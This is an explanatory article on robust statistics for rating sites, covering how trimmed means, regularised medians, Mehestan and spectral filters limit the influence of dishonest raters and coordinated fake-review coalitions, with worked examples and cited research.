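Why should stability under deletion protect against ratings that someone *added*? Suppose the operator looks at every group containing a share 1 − ε of the n posted ratings, picks the group with the smallest standard deviation, and reports its mean. The honest ratings are one such group, so the chosen group is spread no more widely than they are. It may still contain lies. But each of the two groups leaves out only εn ratings, so they have at least (1 − 2ε)n in common. That common part is what remains of either group after deleting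 at most a share ε/(1 − ε) of it. Its mean is therefore close to the mean of the honest ratings and also close to the mean of the chosen ones, which makes those two means close to each other. With ε/(1 − ε) as the deletion level, the bound above puts them at most

2s√(ε/(1 − 2ε))

apart. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2019), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, spell out the same step for whole distributions. If two resilient distributions are close, one can reach a common midpoint by deleting a little from either. The liars can post anything they like, but the analysis only has to compare crowds that could have been honest.

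The search that Steinhardt and colleagues use for this proof takes exponential time in general, when each data point may have many coordinates. For single scores the search is easy, because the group with the smallest spread always consists of consecutive scores in the sorted list.

Adding 25 false ratings to the hotel where most guests gave four stars makes ε = 0.2. If they are all ones, the rule drops exactly those 25 and returns 4.00, the honest mean. If they are all fives, it drops the ten threes and 15 of the fives and returns 4.20. The corrected mean is off by half a star in both cases. Under the rule, then, false ratings close to the honest ones shift the score more than extreme ones do, but only by a limited amount.

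The resilience guarantee is weaker than the example suggests. It allows an error of 0.52 stars in that case, slightly more than the corrected mean's 0.50. At ε = 0.1 it beats the corrected mean only when the honest standard deviation is below about 0.31 stars, and few hotels have guests who agree that closely. The star scale is so short that its endpoints alone keep the error small. On a scale of 0 to 100, with an honest standard deviation of 5 points and ε = 0.1, resilience limits the error to 3.5 points, compared with 5.6 for the corrected mean. On a scale without endpoints, the corrected mean's error has no limit.

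Agreement among honest raters does not remove the error completely. Dishonest raters can make a unanimous honest crowd and one in which a share ε/(1 − ε) dissents produce the same posted ratings. If the dissenters' ratings are far enough from the rest to give their crowd a standard deviation of s, the two crowds' means differ by s√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), so every rule risks an error of at least half that difference. The guarantee above is four times this minimum. Stronger assumptions reduce the error further when ε is small. Steinhardt and colleagues show that with a limit on the k-th moment, a measure of how common extreme values are, the error grows like ε^(1 − 1/k). This is √ε for k = 2 and approaches ε as k increases.

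Resilience gives little protection when honest opinion is split. If five false ratings of 1 are added to the hotel with 48 ones and 52 fives, the smallest-spread rule deletes five honest fives and returns 2.88. The plain mean gives 2.98, which is closer to the honest mean of 3.08.

### When raters are judging a fact

Sometimes the raters are judging a fact, such as whether a listing is genuine, and the operator cares more about the truth than the average opinion. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) finds the best rule for one version of this problem. Each honest expert sees a yes-or-no signal and reports it. The honest experts are equally accurate and share the same prior, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way, and the operator doesn't know how. The dishonest experts know the true answer, see everyone's reports and coordinate.

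The operator returns a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is its distance from the truth. Guo and Kong measure *regret*, the amount by which this loss exceeds that of an ideal aggregator that sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how they are correlated. With k dishonest experts, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is a trimmed mean that discards the k lowest and k highest reports. If 70 of 100 experts say yes and ten are dishonest, this rule returns (70 − 10)/80 = 0.75.

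This holds only if ε is below a threshold that depends on the honest experts' accuracy. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and honest experts are right with probability q whichever answer is true. Then Guo and Kong's condition reduces to ε ≤ 1 − 1/(2q), so correct honest reports must make up at least half of all reports. The threshold is 50 percent for experts who are always right, 37.5 percent for those who are right 80 percent of the time, and 16.7 percent for those who are right 60 percent of the time. Above the threshold, the best rule gives the same answer whatever the experts report.

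The worst-case regret is (1 − ε)(1 − q)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.8, it rises from 0.20 with no liars to 0.27 at ε = 0.2. At the threshold it reaches 0.50, which is no better than a fixed guess. Hiring more experts doesn't lower it, because the honest ones might all make the same mistakes.

Trimming did poorly for the hotel with divided opinion because it magnified a narrow majority. Magnifying a majority helps here because the target is now the truth, and a majority is evidence about it.

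Guo and Kong also show how much the answer depends on the assumptions. If the loss is the *squared* distance from the truth, the best rule depends on the experts' accuracy and on the prior. An operator who knows neither can do no better than answer 1/2 every time, even with no liars. And if honest experts report probabilities, and may be either fully informed or completely ignorant, a single liar is enough to defeat any aggregate. Suppose one honest expert knows the answer and reports 1, 99 know nothing and report 1/2, and one liar reports 0. The operator would see the same reports if the informed expert had reported 0 and the liar 1. The liar is less than one percent of the group, but that is enough because only one honest expert had any information.

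They tested the squared-loss version of their rule on 100 image classifiers and added as many as 40 adversarial ones. When the adversaries always contradicted the honest majority, the rule did much better than plain averaging and slightly better than majority vote. When a few adversaries answered at random, plain averaging did better, because the rule protects against an attack that did not occur in that test.

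### Guessing the dishonest share wrong

The corrected mean, the smallest-spread rule and the best trimmed mean all require ε, which an operator rarely knows. For the seller with an honest average of 4.5, an operator who assumes there are no liars when there are ten uses the plain mean and may be off by 0.32. One who assumes 30 percent when there are none gets a corrected score of 5.14, which is above the scale's maximum. For the experts, Guo and Kong report that regret grows roughly linearly with the error in the assumed number of liars.

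Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, describe the general dilemma. Most robust methods take an assumed upper limit on ε. A guess that is too low voids the guarantee, and one that is too high widens the error. Their way out is to run the method with many guesses and compare the answers. Suppose a method gives these results:

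| Assumed limit on ε | Score and guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| 10% | 4.2 ± 0.2 |
| 20% | 4.1 ± 0.4 |
| 40% | 3.9 ± 1.3 |

If the assumed limit is at or above the true share, the range contains the honest score, so all such ranges must overlap. The ranges for 10, 20 and 40 percent all overlap between 4.0 and 4.4. The range for 5 percent lies entirely above 4.4, so more than 5 percent of the ratings must be false. The operator can then pick any score between 4.0 and 4.4. If the true share is 20 percent, both this score and the honest one are within 0.4 of 4.1, so they are at most 0.8 apart. In general, the error is at most twice what the method would guarantee if the operator knew the right limit. Jain and colleagues prove that no way of combining the answers can improve on that factor of two.

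When applied to the corrected mean, this procedure returns the plain mean. The ranges are nested and all contain the plain mean, which is the only point left when the assumed share of dishonest raters shrinks to zero. So an operator who knows neither ε nor how closely honest raters agree can use the plain mean and lose at most a factor of two.

The method requires knowing how wide each range should be, which for the smallest-spread rule depends on s. Jain and colleagues show that if ε and s are both unknown, no procedure can do as well as an operator who knows them. Suppose 90 guests give four stars and ten give one. If all 100 are honest, ε is zero and the right answer is 3.7. But the ten could be a ring and the honest guests unanimous, which would make s zero and the right answer 4.0. An operator who knew ε and s would get the exact answer in either case, while a procedure without that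 information has to return the same number for both and so must be wrong in at least one.

In experiments, a wrong guess about the corrupted share often does little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the corrupted share at 20 percent and varied the guess from 1 to 46 percent. Of the five methods that used the guess, four gave nearly the same error throughout, and one got worse when the guess was too low. But those tests used simulated corruption, and a ring of dishonest raters that knows the operator's guess can choose its ratings with that guess in mind.

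Not knowing the share of dishonest raters harms error bars much more than scores. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) considers bell-curve data in which an unknown share, ε, is false. An estimate of the centre can still be about as accurate as if ε were known, but an interval that reliably contains the true centre has to be exponentially wider, because the estimate's accuracy depends on ε and the data don't reveal it. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) finds that not knowing ε also makes intervals fundamentally harder to construct for counts of successes and failures, the closest case to thumbs up and thumbs down. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies the same problem for data with many coordinates. A site that can't bound its share of dishonest raters may therefore publish a fairly accurate score without being able to tell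 how accurate it is.

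## What protects an item that few honest raters have scored?

The bounds so far depend on the share of dishonest raters among those who scored an item, which can reach 100 percent for an obscure item even on a site where most raters are honest. If a new café has no reviews, one false five-star rating gives it a mean and median of 5. Hoang (2023), in *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance*, notes that most items on the web are never reviewed, and that when an item's only rater is malicious, the median is that rater's score.

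No aggregate can recover honest opinion about the café, because no honest rater has scored it. The operator can still limit the weight of any one rater's score.

### A limit for each rater

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) defines an aggregate as *L-Lipschitz resilient* if removing one rater's scores never changes any item's score by more than L, whatever the raters submitted. Removing F raters one after another changes a score by at most F × L, so F dishonest raters can't shift it by more than that. The bound depends on the number of dishonest raters, not their share, so it holds even for an item that only dishonest raters have scored. One person with many accounts counts as many raters, so the bound grows with the number of accounts.

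On a scale without endpoints, neither the mean nor the median has this property for any L. One rater can move the mean anywhere, and the median can jump when opinion is split. Allouah and colleagues, who break ties towards zero, give the example of a crowd where half the ratings are 0 and half are 2L. One more rating of 2L moves the median from 0 to 2L, twice the permitted amount, however large the crowd is. They note that the trimmed mean fails in a similar way.

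Because a star scale has endpoints, the mean and the median both meet the definition for some L. If an unrated item starts at three stars, L is 2 for each, which guarantees only that the first rater can't push the score below one or above five. One rater among n can move the mean by at most 4/n stars, or 0.1 stars when there are 40 raters. The median can still jump by two stars with any number of raters if opinion is evenly split between one and five stars.

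### The regularised median

The ordinary median is the number z that minimises the sum of the distances |z − rating|. Allouah and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from zero, and their *quadratically regularised median* minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − rating|.

An item that nobody has rated has a score of zero. On a five-star scale, it makes sense to measure from the middle, so three stars become 0 and the ratings run from −2 to 2.

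The slope of this expression at z is z/L, plus the number of ratings below z, minus the number above. At the minimum the slope is zero, so

z = L × (ratings above z − ratings below z),

unless the score comes to rest exactly on somebody's rating. In mechanical terms, each rater pulls the score towards their own rating with one unit of force, however far away that rating is, while a spring pulls it back towards zero with force z/L. Hoang's slogan for this is "one person, one unit force".

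A new rater changes the slope of the function being minimized by at most 1 at any point. The penalty makes that slope rise by 1/L for every unit that z increases, and the distances can only make it rise faster. Moving z by L is therefore always enough to offset the new rater's effect on the slope, so the minimum moves by at most L.

With L = 0.1, three dishonest raters can move an item that no one else has rated from 0 to at most 0.3, or from 3.0 stars to 3.3. This limit would hold even if the site accepted scores of any size.

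The rule also makes the median jump less when opinion is split. The hotel with 48 ones and 52 fives gets 0.1 × (52 − 48) = 0.4, or 3.4 stars. Five false one-star ratings lower this to −0.1, or 2.9 stars, while the ordinary median falls from 5 to 1.

### The cost to honest raters

The limit applies to honest raters too. If ten of them all give an item five stars, which is 2 on the centred scale, its score rises only to 1.0, or 4.0 stars. It takes 20 unanimous raters to reach 5.0. The operator can choose L, but no formula with the same L can avoid this limit, because n raters can never move an item further than nL from its default, and the formula cannot distinguish honest raters from dishonest ones.

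| L | Unrated item after three false fives | Honest fives needed to reach 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.06 stars | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1 |

Less obviously, this protection also distorts rankings. With L = 0.1, a café with four honest reviews gets 3.4 stars whether all four are fives or all four are fours. A restaurant with ten four-star reviews gets 4.0, so it ranks above the café even if every café review is a five. Until an item has enough ratings, its score depends mostly on how many people liked it and very little on how much they liked it.

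The F × L guarantee is too weak to be useful for popular items. If 100 liars join 10,000 honest raters, F × L is 10 stars, which is more than the length of the scale, while the plain mean moves by at most 0.04. The regularised median also behaves more like the ordinary median as ratings accumulate. With 480 one-star and 520 five-star ratings it gives 5.0 stars, and adding 50 false one-star ratings lowers it to 2.0. A limit per rater is therefore most useful for items with few ratings, while those with many are better protected by a limit on the dishonest share.

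### A mean with the same limit

Allouah and colleagues also construct an average that respects the limit, the *Lipschitz-robustified mean*. It computes a regularised median with L/4 in place of L, then moves any rating more than nL/4 from that median to the nearest value within that distance, where n is the number of ratings. It then averages the adjusted ratings.

One extra rater can affect this result in three ways. The centre of the interval moves by at most L/4 and its half-width grows by L/4, and each of these changes moves the mean by no more than the same amount. The extra rating itself lies inside the interval, so it directly moves the mean by at most about the interval's full width divided by n, which is L/2, bringing the total to L.

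The interval widens with every rating, so it eventually contains all the ratings, and the result is then the ordinary mean. If all ratings lie between −Δ and Δ, so does the centre, and no rating is more than 2Δ from it. The interval is certain to reach that far once nL/4 ≥ 2Δ, or n ≥ 8Δ/L. For the star scale, with Δ = 2 and L = 0.1, that is 160 raters.

Often fewer ratings are enough. For the divided hotel with 100 guests, the interval already covers the whole scale, so the score is the plain mean both before and after the five false ratings. But when ratings are scarce, the method is even more cautious than the regularised median, and ten unanimous five-star ratings give a score of only 3.5 stars.

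An operator who knows that ratings run from one to five gains little from the Lipschitz-robustified mean, since the plain mean already keeps each rater's effect below 0.1 when there are more than 40 raters. Its advantage is that the operator doesn't need to know Δ, which matters when the numbers to be averaged have no natural limits, as with the adjustments that put different raters on a common scale.

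### Raters who use different scales

When an item has few ratings, its score depends heavily on who happened to rate it, even if they are all honest. Hoang describes a "Parisian reviewer problem", where habitual complainers supply most of an item's scores, and a "Marseillais reviewer problem", where habitual exaggerators do.

Stretching each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 1 can fail badly when raters score different items. Suppose there are 100 items with true values from 1 to 100, and each rater scores the first item, the second and one other. After stretching, the first item gets 0, the second usually gets something near 0, and the other gets 1. Items 3 to 100 therefore all score 1, even though every rater was honest and they all agreed. Allouah and colleagues use this construction to prove that, under mild conditions, no method works if it rescales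 each rater's scores in isolation and then combines them item by item.

The Mehestan method uses the items that raters have in common. In one example, half the raters score the first three of four items and the other half score the last three. Everyone agrees about the items, but the two groups use different scales.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
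| Group A reports | −3 | −2 | 0 | |
| Group B reports | | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| A, stretched | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | |
| B, stretched | | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A, adjusted | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.83 | |
| B, adjusted | | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

Mehestan first stretches each rater's scores, then compares the gaps that two raters leave between the same pair of items. Here both groups leave a gap of 0.67 between items 2 and 3, so no rescaling is needed. If B's gap had been twice A's, each B rater would in effect have voted to double A's scale. Next, Mehestan compares the levels of the scores. Group A's scores are 0.33 higher than B's on both shared items, and averaging over all raters moves A down by 0.17 and B up by 0.17. The groups now agree on the shared items, and the gaps between the four items have the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, as they do in the true scores. Finally, Mehestan takes the regularised median of the adjusted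 scores for each item.

When raters can influence one another's scales, a dishonest rater could try to shrink a critic's scale until that critic seems to have no preferences. Mehestan therefore combines the votes on scale and level with the Lipschitz-robustified mean, and runs every step at L/7. One rater can then change an item's score by at most L/7 through other raters' scales, 5L/7 through their levels and L/7 through the final median, for a total of L.

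Mehestan is also certain to recover the true scores, up to a change of scale, under three conditions. All raters must agree apart from their scales, any two of them must have scored at least one pair of items that both tell apart, and every item must have at least

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

raters. For the four items above, with L = 0.1, that is 80 × 4², or 1,280 raters per item. (The formula appears to leave out the factor of seven from running each step at L/7, in which case the safe figure is 8,960.) Few cafés have that many reviews. For an obscure item, then, Mehestan guarantees that a few liars can't do much, but not that the score is right. Halving L doubles the number of raters required, and Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this trade-off.

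### Tests on simulated ratings

Allouah and colleagues simulated 150 raters and 300 items, drawing the true scores from a bell curve and giving each honest rater a random scale. The chance that a rater scored any given item ranged from 2.5 to 20 percent. To make the gaps in the data uneven, they also removed the scores that half the raters gave to the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave to the worst fifth. They repeated each test 20 times and measured the correlation between the results and the true scores.

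With no dishonest raters, Mehestan recovered the true scores well once ratings were dense enough. Stretching each rater's scores and taking the median did not recover them well even at the highest densities, and taking the median of the raw scores did worse. But at the lowest densities, stretching and taking the median beat Mehestan, probably because too few raters had scored the same items. Setting L to 0.1 instead of removing the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

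In the test with liars, each honest rater scored about 8 percent of the items, while the liars scored every item and all submitted the same random scores. The dishonest share ε went up to about 14 percent. Liars outnumber honest raters on a typical item once ε passes about 7 percent, and at 14 percent an item has roughly 20 false scores and 10 honest ones. Mehestan with L = 0.1 performed much better than the version with no limit, which did poorly.

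The guarantee alone doesn't explain this success. Twenty liars with L = 0.1 could in principle shift a score by 2.0, twice the full range of a rater's stretched scores. These liars submitted random numbers, and a ring that chose its scores to do the most damage might have shifted the result further. The honest raters also agreed perfectly apart from their scales, which real raters never do.

This last assumption may be hard to relax. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient method can always recover, from sparse ratings, a preference that only a *majority* of sufficiently active raters share. One reason to think so is that a single rater can decide the majority, as when 50 people prefer one café and 50 prefer another. A rule that always reported the majority's preference by a clear margin would then have to change its output sharply because of one person. For a single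 item, the regularised median avoids this by reporting a very small margin. No one has proved whether any rule can do something similar across many items when raters use different scales and have each seen only a few of the items.

### Use in Tournesol

Mehestan runs on Tournesol, an open-source platform where volunteers compare online videos two at a time, by moving a slider between them, so that it can recommend the best ones. *Tournesol* (2021) describes the platform's first scoring method, Licchavi, which computed each contributor's scores and the overall scores together by minimising a single function. The current pipeline, Solidago, first assigns each contributor a voting right, then converts their comparisons into individual scores, and then uses Mehestan to bring those scores to a common scale.

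Allouah and colleagues prove that a contributor with voting right w can move any score by at most w × L, where L is the limit for a voting right of 1. If L = 0.1, an account with a voting right of 0.2 can move a video's score by at most 0.02. Solidago bases voting rights on the contributor's email domain, because some domains make it hard to open many accounts, and on an algorithm that spreads trust from one contributor to another.

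## Can a coalition be exposed by looking at many items at once?

The methods described so far mostly compute an item's score from that item's ratings alone. But a site also has each rater's scores for other items, and a coalition that promotes many items leaves a pattern across them that may not be visible in the ratings of any single item.

Suppose every rater scores the same d items. Each rater is then a list of d numbers, or a *vector*, and the aggregate is a list of d scores. If the errors in those scores are e₁, e₂ and so on up to e_d, the *total error* is

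√(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_d²),

which is the ordinary distance between the reported list and the honest one. An error of 0.1 on one item gives a total error of 0.1, while an error of 0.1 on each of 100 items gives 1.0.

### Small errors that add up

Suppose raters score 100 items, and each score is measured as its distance above or below that item's honest mean. Honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star, and an honest rater's score for one item is unrelated to their score for the next. (This is a simplification, because real star ratings are whole numbers on a short scale.) A tenth of the raters are dishonest and score every item exactly one star above its honest mean.

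The plain mean is then 0.1 too high on each item, for a total error of 1.0. The median is 0.14 too high on each item, as in the earlier bell-curve case, for a total error of 1.4. Both errors look small on a single item, but the totals grow with √d and would reach 10 and 14 with 10,000 items.

Removing the raters who are furthest from everyone else doesn't help. An honest rater is typically about one star from the mean on each item, which puts them about √100 = 10 from the mean across 100 items. The dishonest raters are also at a distance of 10. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, say the key conceptual difficulty is that with many dimensions, nobody can pick out the outliers one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way. They add that the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the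 raters, can have an error of order ε√d too.

Statisticians knew of accurate methods, but these were too slow. One takes the median of each of a huge number of weighted combinations of the items, then looks for a list of scores that fits all the medians. The number of combinations grows exponentially with d, and for scale, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The smallest-spread rule described earlier has the same problem. According to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016), every fast method known before 2016 could tolerate only a dishonest share that shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

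### The trace a coalition leaves

A more careful coalition, again 10 percent of the raters, could rate every item as honest people would and then add 0.3 stars.

The coalition can't be detected from the scores on one item. It raises their variance only from 1 to 1.008, and 38 percent of its members still score the item below the honest median. Measuring each rater's distance from the mean across all items helps little, because the squared distance averages 109 for coalition members and 100 for honest raters, with a standard deviation of about 14 among honest raters.

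But suppose the operator adds up each rater's 100 scores and divides by 10. The sum of 100 unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 10, so for honest raters the result is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For coalition members it is centred on 100 × 0.3/10 = 3. The gap between the two groups adds

0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81

to the variance, which rises from 1 to 1.81.

The same number appears in the *covariance matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each item. Its diagonal holds the variance of each item, and the other entries measure how far two items' scores rise and fall together. The coalition adds only 0.09 × 0.3² = 0.0081 to each entry, but there are 10,000 entries and the additions all have the same sign. If each rater's scores are added up and divided by 10, the variance of the result is the sum of all the entries divided by 100. The coalition therefore contributes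 10,000 × 0.0081 / 100 = 0.81 to that variance, as before.

No coalition of this size can move the mean that far without leaving such a trace. If the average coalition member is at a distance D from the honest mean, the coalition moves the overall mean by δ = εD. The gap between the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction, which is the same as

δ²(1 − ε)/ε.

The members can offset a little of this excess variance by varying less than honest raters do. If they all submit identical scores, the total variance falls by ε, or 0.1 here, so they can move the mean by about 0.1 in total with no excess variance. As with single scores, no method can avoid an error of order ε.

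Suppose the coalition instead splits into ten groups, each with 1 percent of the raters, and each group promotes its own ten items by 0.95 stars. Every member is still about 3 from the honest mean, but each group now adds only 0.09 to the variance in its own direction, which is much harder to notice. The total error also drops, from 0.30 to 0.095, because the groups no longer push in the same direction. This is why Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a method can miss some outliers as long as it finds any "conspiracy", their term for a group large enough and united enough to move the mean.

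### The spectral filter

The operator doesn't know in advance which items a coalition is promoting. The *spectral filter* finds the suspicious direction from the ratings themselves:

1. Compute the mean score of each item and the covariance matrix.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance. A direction here is a set of weights, one per item, whose squares add up to 1. Applying the weights to a rater's scores gives that rater a single number. (The best weights are the matrix's top eigenvector, which standard software finds quickly.)
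3. If the variance in that direction is no greater than honest raters would produce, stop and report the current mean.
4. Otherwise, remove the raters whose numbers are extreme, or give them less weight.
5. Return to step 1 with the raters who are left.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 raters belong to the coalition that adds 0.3 stars. Step 2 finds a direction that gives every item nearly the same weight. The variance along that direction is about 1.81, so the filter goes on to step 4. Suppose it sets the cutoffs at −2.5 and 2.5. In a bell curve, 1.2 percent of raters would fall outside them, but here 8 percent do. Removing those raters takes out about 691 coalition members and 112 honest raters.

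The variance in that direction falls to about 1.00, which is normal, even though 309 coalition members whose own scores happened to be low are still in the data. The coalition now shifts the mean by only 0.06, down from 0.30 and less than the random error of about 0.1.

The cutoff depends on what the operator knows about honest raters. If their scores follow a bell curve, the operator can look for a distance beyond which there are far more raters than the curve predicts, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) do in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. They found that measuring this distance from the median works better in practice than measuring it from the mean, because the coalition has already shifted the mean.

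If the operator knows only that honest variance is limited, the filter has no curve to compare the data with, so it picks the cutoff at random. It gives each rater a suspicion score based on squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction, draws a random number between zero and the highest score, and removes everyone whose score is above that number. This removes some honest raters too, but the method works as long as each round is expected to remove at least as many dishonest raters as honest ones, because the dishonest raters then run out before the filter has done much harm. Alternatively, the filter can reduce each rater's weight in proportion to the suspicion score, which avoids randomness but, according to Diakonikolas and Kane, tends to be slower in practice.

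A coalition that knows about the filter can set up decoys. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, point out that two false raters placed far out on opposite sides of the mean can make the variance in that direction arbitrarily large. The two cancel out, so they do not move the mean, but they can hide the direction in which the rest of the coalition is pushing. The filter handles this by repeating its steps, removing the decoys first and then finding the next direction. Lai and colleagues instead discard or down-weight the most distant raters, accept the plain mean in the half of the directions with the least variance, and repeat the procedure in the other half, finishing with a median.

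### Guarantees and running times

Lai and colleagues and Diakonikolas and colleagues found their methods independently in 2016. For bell-curve data with the same variance in every direction, the first team's error is of order ε√(log d), which is not quite independent of the number of items but grows very slowly. The second team's error doesn't depend on d at all. In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the filter also needs close to the smallest possible number of raters. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, their guarantees are:

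| Assumption about honest raters | Total error | Raters needed | With d = 100, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 in every direction, extreme scores as rare as in a bell curve | ε√(log(1/ε)) | d/ε² | error 0.15, 10,000 raters |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | d/ε | error 0.32σ, 1,000 raters |

Under each assumption, no method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor. The error rates match those that resilience gives for single scores, and the filter achieves them for many items without an exponential search.

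If the scores follow an exact bell curve, the lowest possible error is of order ε, slightly below the first row. Whether a fast method can reach it seems to depend on the attack. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2023) gives a method that reaches it in almost linear time when dishonest raters can only add scores, chosen without seeing the honest ones. For attacks that can also replace honest scores, *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) cites a proof that no fast method in a broad class called statistical query algorithms can beat ε√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.1, this is about 1.5 times ε.

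The honest mean can be estimated more accurately under some attacks. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) covers dishonest raters who score like honest ones but shift their scores, as the coalition that adds 0.3 stars does, and who choose their shifts without seeing the data. If these raters are a small enough share of the total, the honest mean can be recovered to any accuracy, given enough raters. A coalition that knew this would imitate honest raters less closely.

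Computing time is no longer an obstacle to checking many items at once. Lai and colleagues' program handled 5,000 raters and 500 items on a laptop in a couple of seconds. The method in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) scores raters on many directions at once. Its running time is close to n × d for n raters and d items, which is about the time needed to read the ratings. Earlier methods took up to 1/ε⁶ times as long, where ε is the share of dishonest raters, or a million times as long at ε = 0.1. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026) still lists the 2019 method as the fastest.

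Oliveira, Rico and Thompson's own methods adjust raters' weights step by step, and adapt to how common extreme honest scores are without being told. They are proved to work when the share of weight they may remove, which must slightly exceed ε, is below one third. In simulations all four versions showed the same threshold. Between one third and one half the problem is still solvable in principle. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, work out the best possible error for bell-curve data at every dishonest share below one half. With variance 1, the squared total error is of the order of the larger of

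d/(n(1 − 2ε)) and ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first term is the usual random error with n reduced to n(1 − 2ε), as if each dishonest rater cancelled out one honest rater. If 400 of 1,000 raters are dishonest, the operator has about as much information as 200 honest raters would provide. The second term is the coalition's contribution, which grows only slowly as ε approaches one half. These terms describe the limit of what can be learned from the data, but Peng and Neykov do not offer a fast method that reaches it.

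### Tests with many raters and with few

In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter on simulated data with 100 to 400 dimensions and ε = 0.1. Its error was almost the same as the error of the mean of the honest points alone, while the errors of the plain mean and the geometric median grew with the number of dimensions. But the tests used a lot of data, with 100,000 points for 100 dimensions and 400,000 points for 400 dimensions.

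*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* tested 500 points in 500 dimensions, again with a tenth of the points corrupted. The plain mean had a total error of 2.47, while the standard filter had a total error of 13.49, more than five times as large.

Step 3 goes wrong because, with so few raters, some direction will have a high variance by chance. For honest bell-curve data, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/n))², which is 4 when n = d. The standard filter treated anything above 1.69 as suspicious, so it could keep removing honest raters and never reach its stopping point. In the study, raising the threshold to allow for chance reduced the error to 1.07, about what the honest points alone would give. Item-by-item medians and trimmed means did considerably worse than the corrected filter, and with many corrupted points they did worse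 than the plain mean.

For the 100-item coalition, the largest variance expected by chance is 1.21 with 10,000 raters, so 1.81 stands out. With 100 raters, the largest variance expected by chance is 4, so the coalition's 0.81 cannot be distinguished from chance variation.

### How well ratings fit the assumptions

The guarantee limits total error, but a coalition can concentrate that error on one item. Suppose a tenth of 10,000 raters add one star to a single café and rate the other 99 items honestly. They raise the café's score by 0.1 and the variance of its ratings by 0.09. Chance alone can add 0.21 to the variance in some direction, so the filter won't detect them. Using the median of the café's own ratings limits the damage to about 0.14 however the coalition votes, so looking at the other 99 items gains the operator very little. The filter is much more useful against someone selling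 ratings to fifty sellers than against one seller who has bought ratings only for itself.

Suppose honest raters also differ in generosity, so that each tends to score everything a little high or a little low, with a standard deviation of 0.3 stars. This adds 0.09 to every entry in the covariance matrix, and so adds 9 to the variance in the direction that weights all items equally. Honest variance there is now 10, and the coalition's extra 0.81 is easy to miss. An operator could first subtract each rater's average score, which would remove both the differences in generosity and this coalition's uniform shift. But subtraction would not remove the effect of a coalition that raised 50 items and lowered the other 50, and that effect could be masked if honest raters' tastes varied along the same split. In general, when the normal variance in each direction is unknown, Oliveira, Rico and Thompson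 find that fast methods have an extra error of order σ√ε, where σ² is the greatest honest variance in any direction. They cite evidence that this error may be impossible to avoid without far more data or computing time.

The filter also needs raters who have scored every item. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 10,000 such raters for 100 items and a million for 10,000 cafés. *Robust Mean Estimation on Highly Incomplete Data with Arbitrary Outliers* (2020) gives a method that fills in the missing ratings once, then starts from the item-by-item medians and improves its estimate of the mean in rounds. One of its error guarantees depends on ε/γ, where γ measures how complete the data are. If γ is 0.1, a dishonest share of 2 percent does roughly as much harm as 20 percent would with complete data. Tables with most ratings missing need other methods.

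The filter works on whole raters, so it suits fake accounts better than accounts hijacked to change one review. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) studies attackers who alter individual entries, and finds that when some entries can be worked out from others, it is best to repair the altered entries before estimating the mean.

The most serious problem is that an honest minority can look exactly like a coalition. If a tenth of guests honestly like all 100 items 0.3 stars more than everyone else does, they produce the same covariance matrix as the dishonest tenth. The filter would remove most of these honest guests and move the scores away from the average opinion of all honest guests.

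Diakonikolas and colleagues saw something like this in 2017 when they tried their filter on the genetic data of 1,387 Europeans. These data form a rough map of Europe when plotted in two dimensions. After the researchers added false points, the filter removed most of them and recovered the map, but it also removed some real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey, and the researchers thought it reasonable for any robust method to treat them as outliers. On a rating site, the equivalent would be discarding the scores of honest customers.

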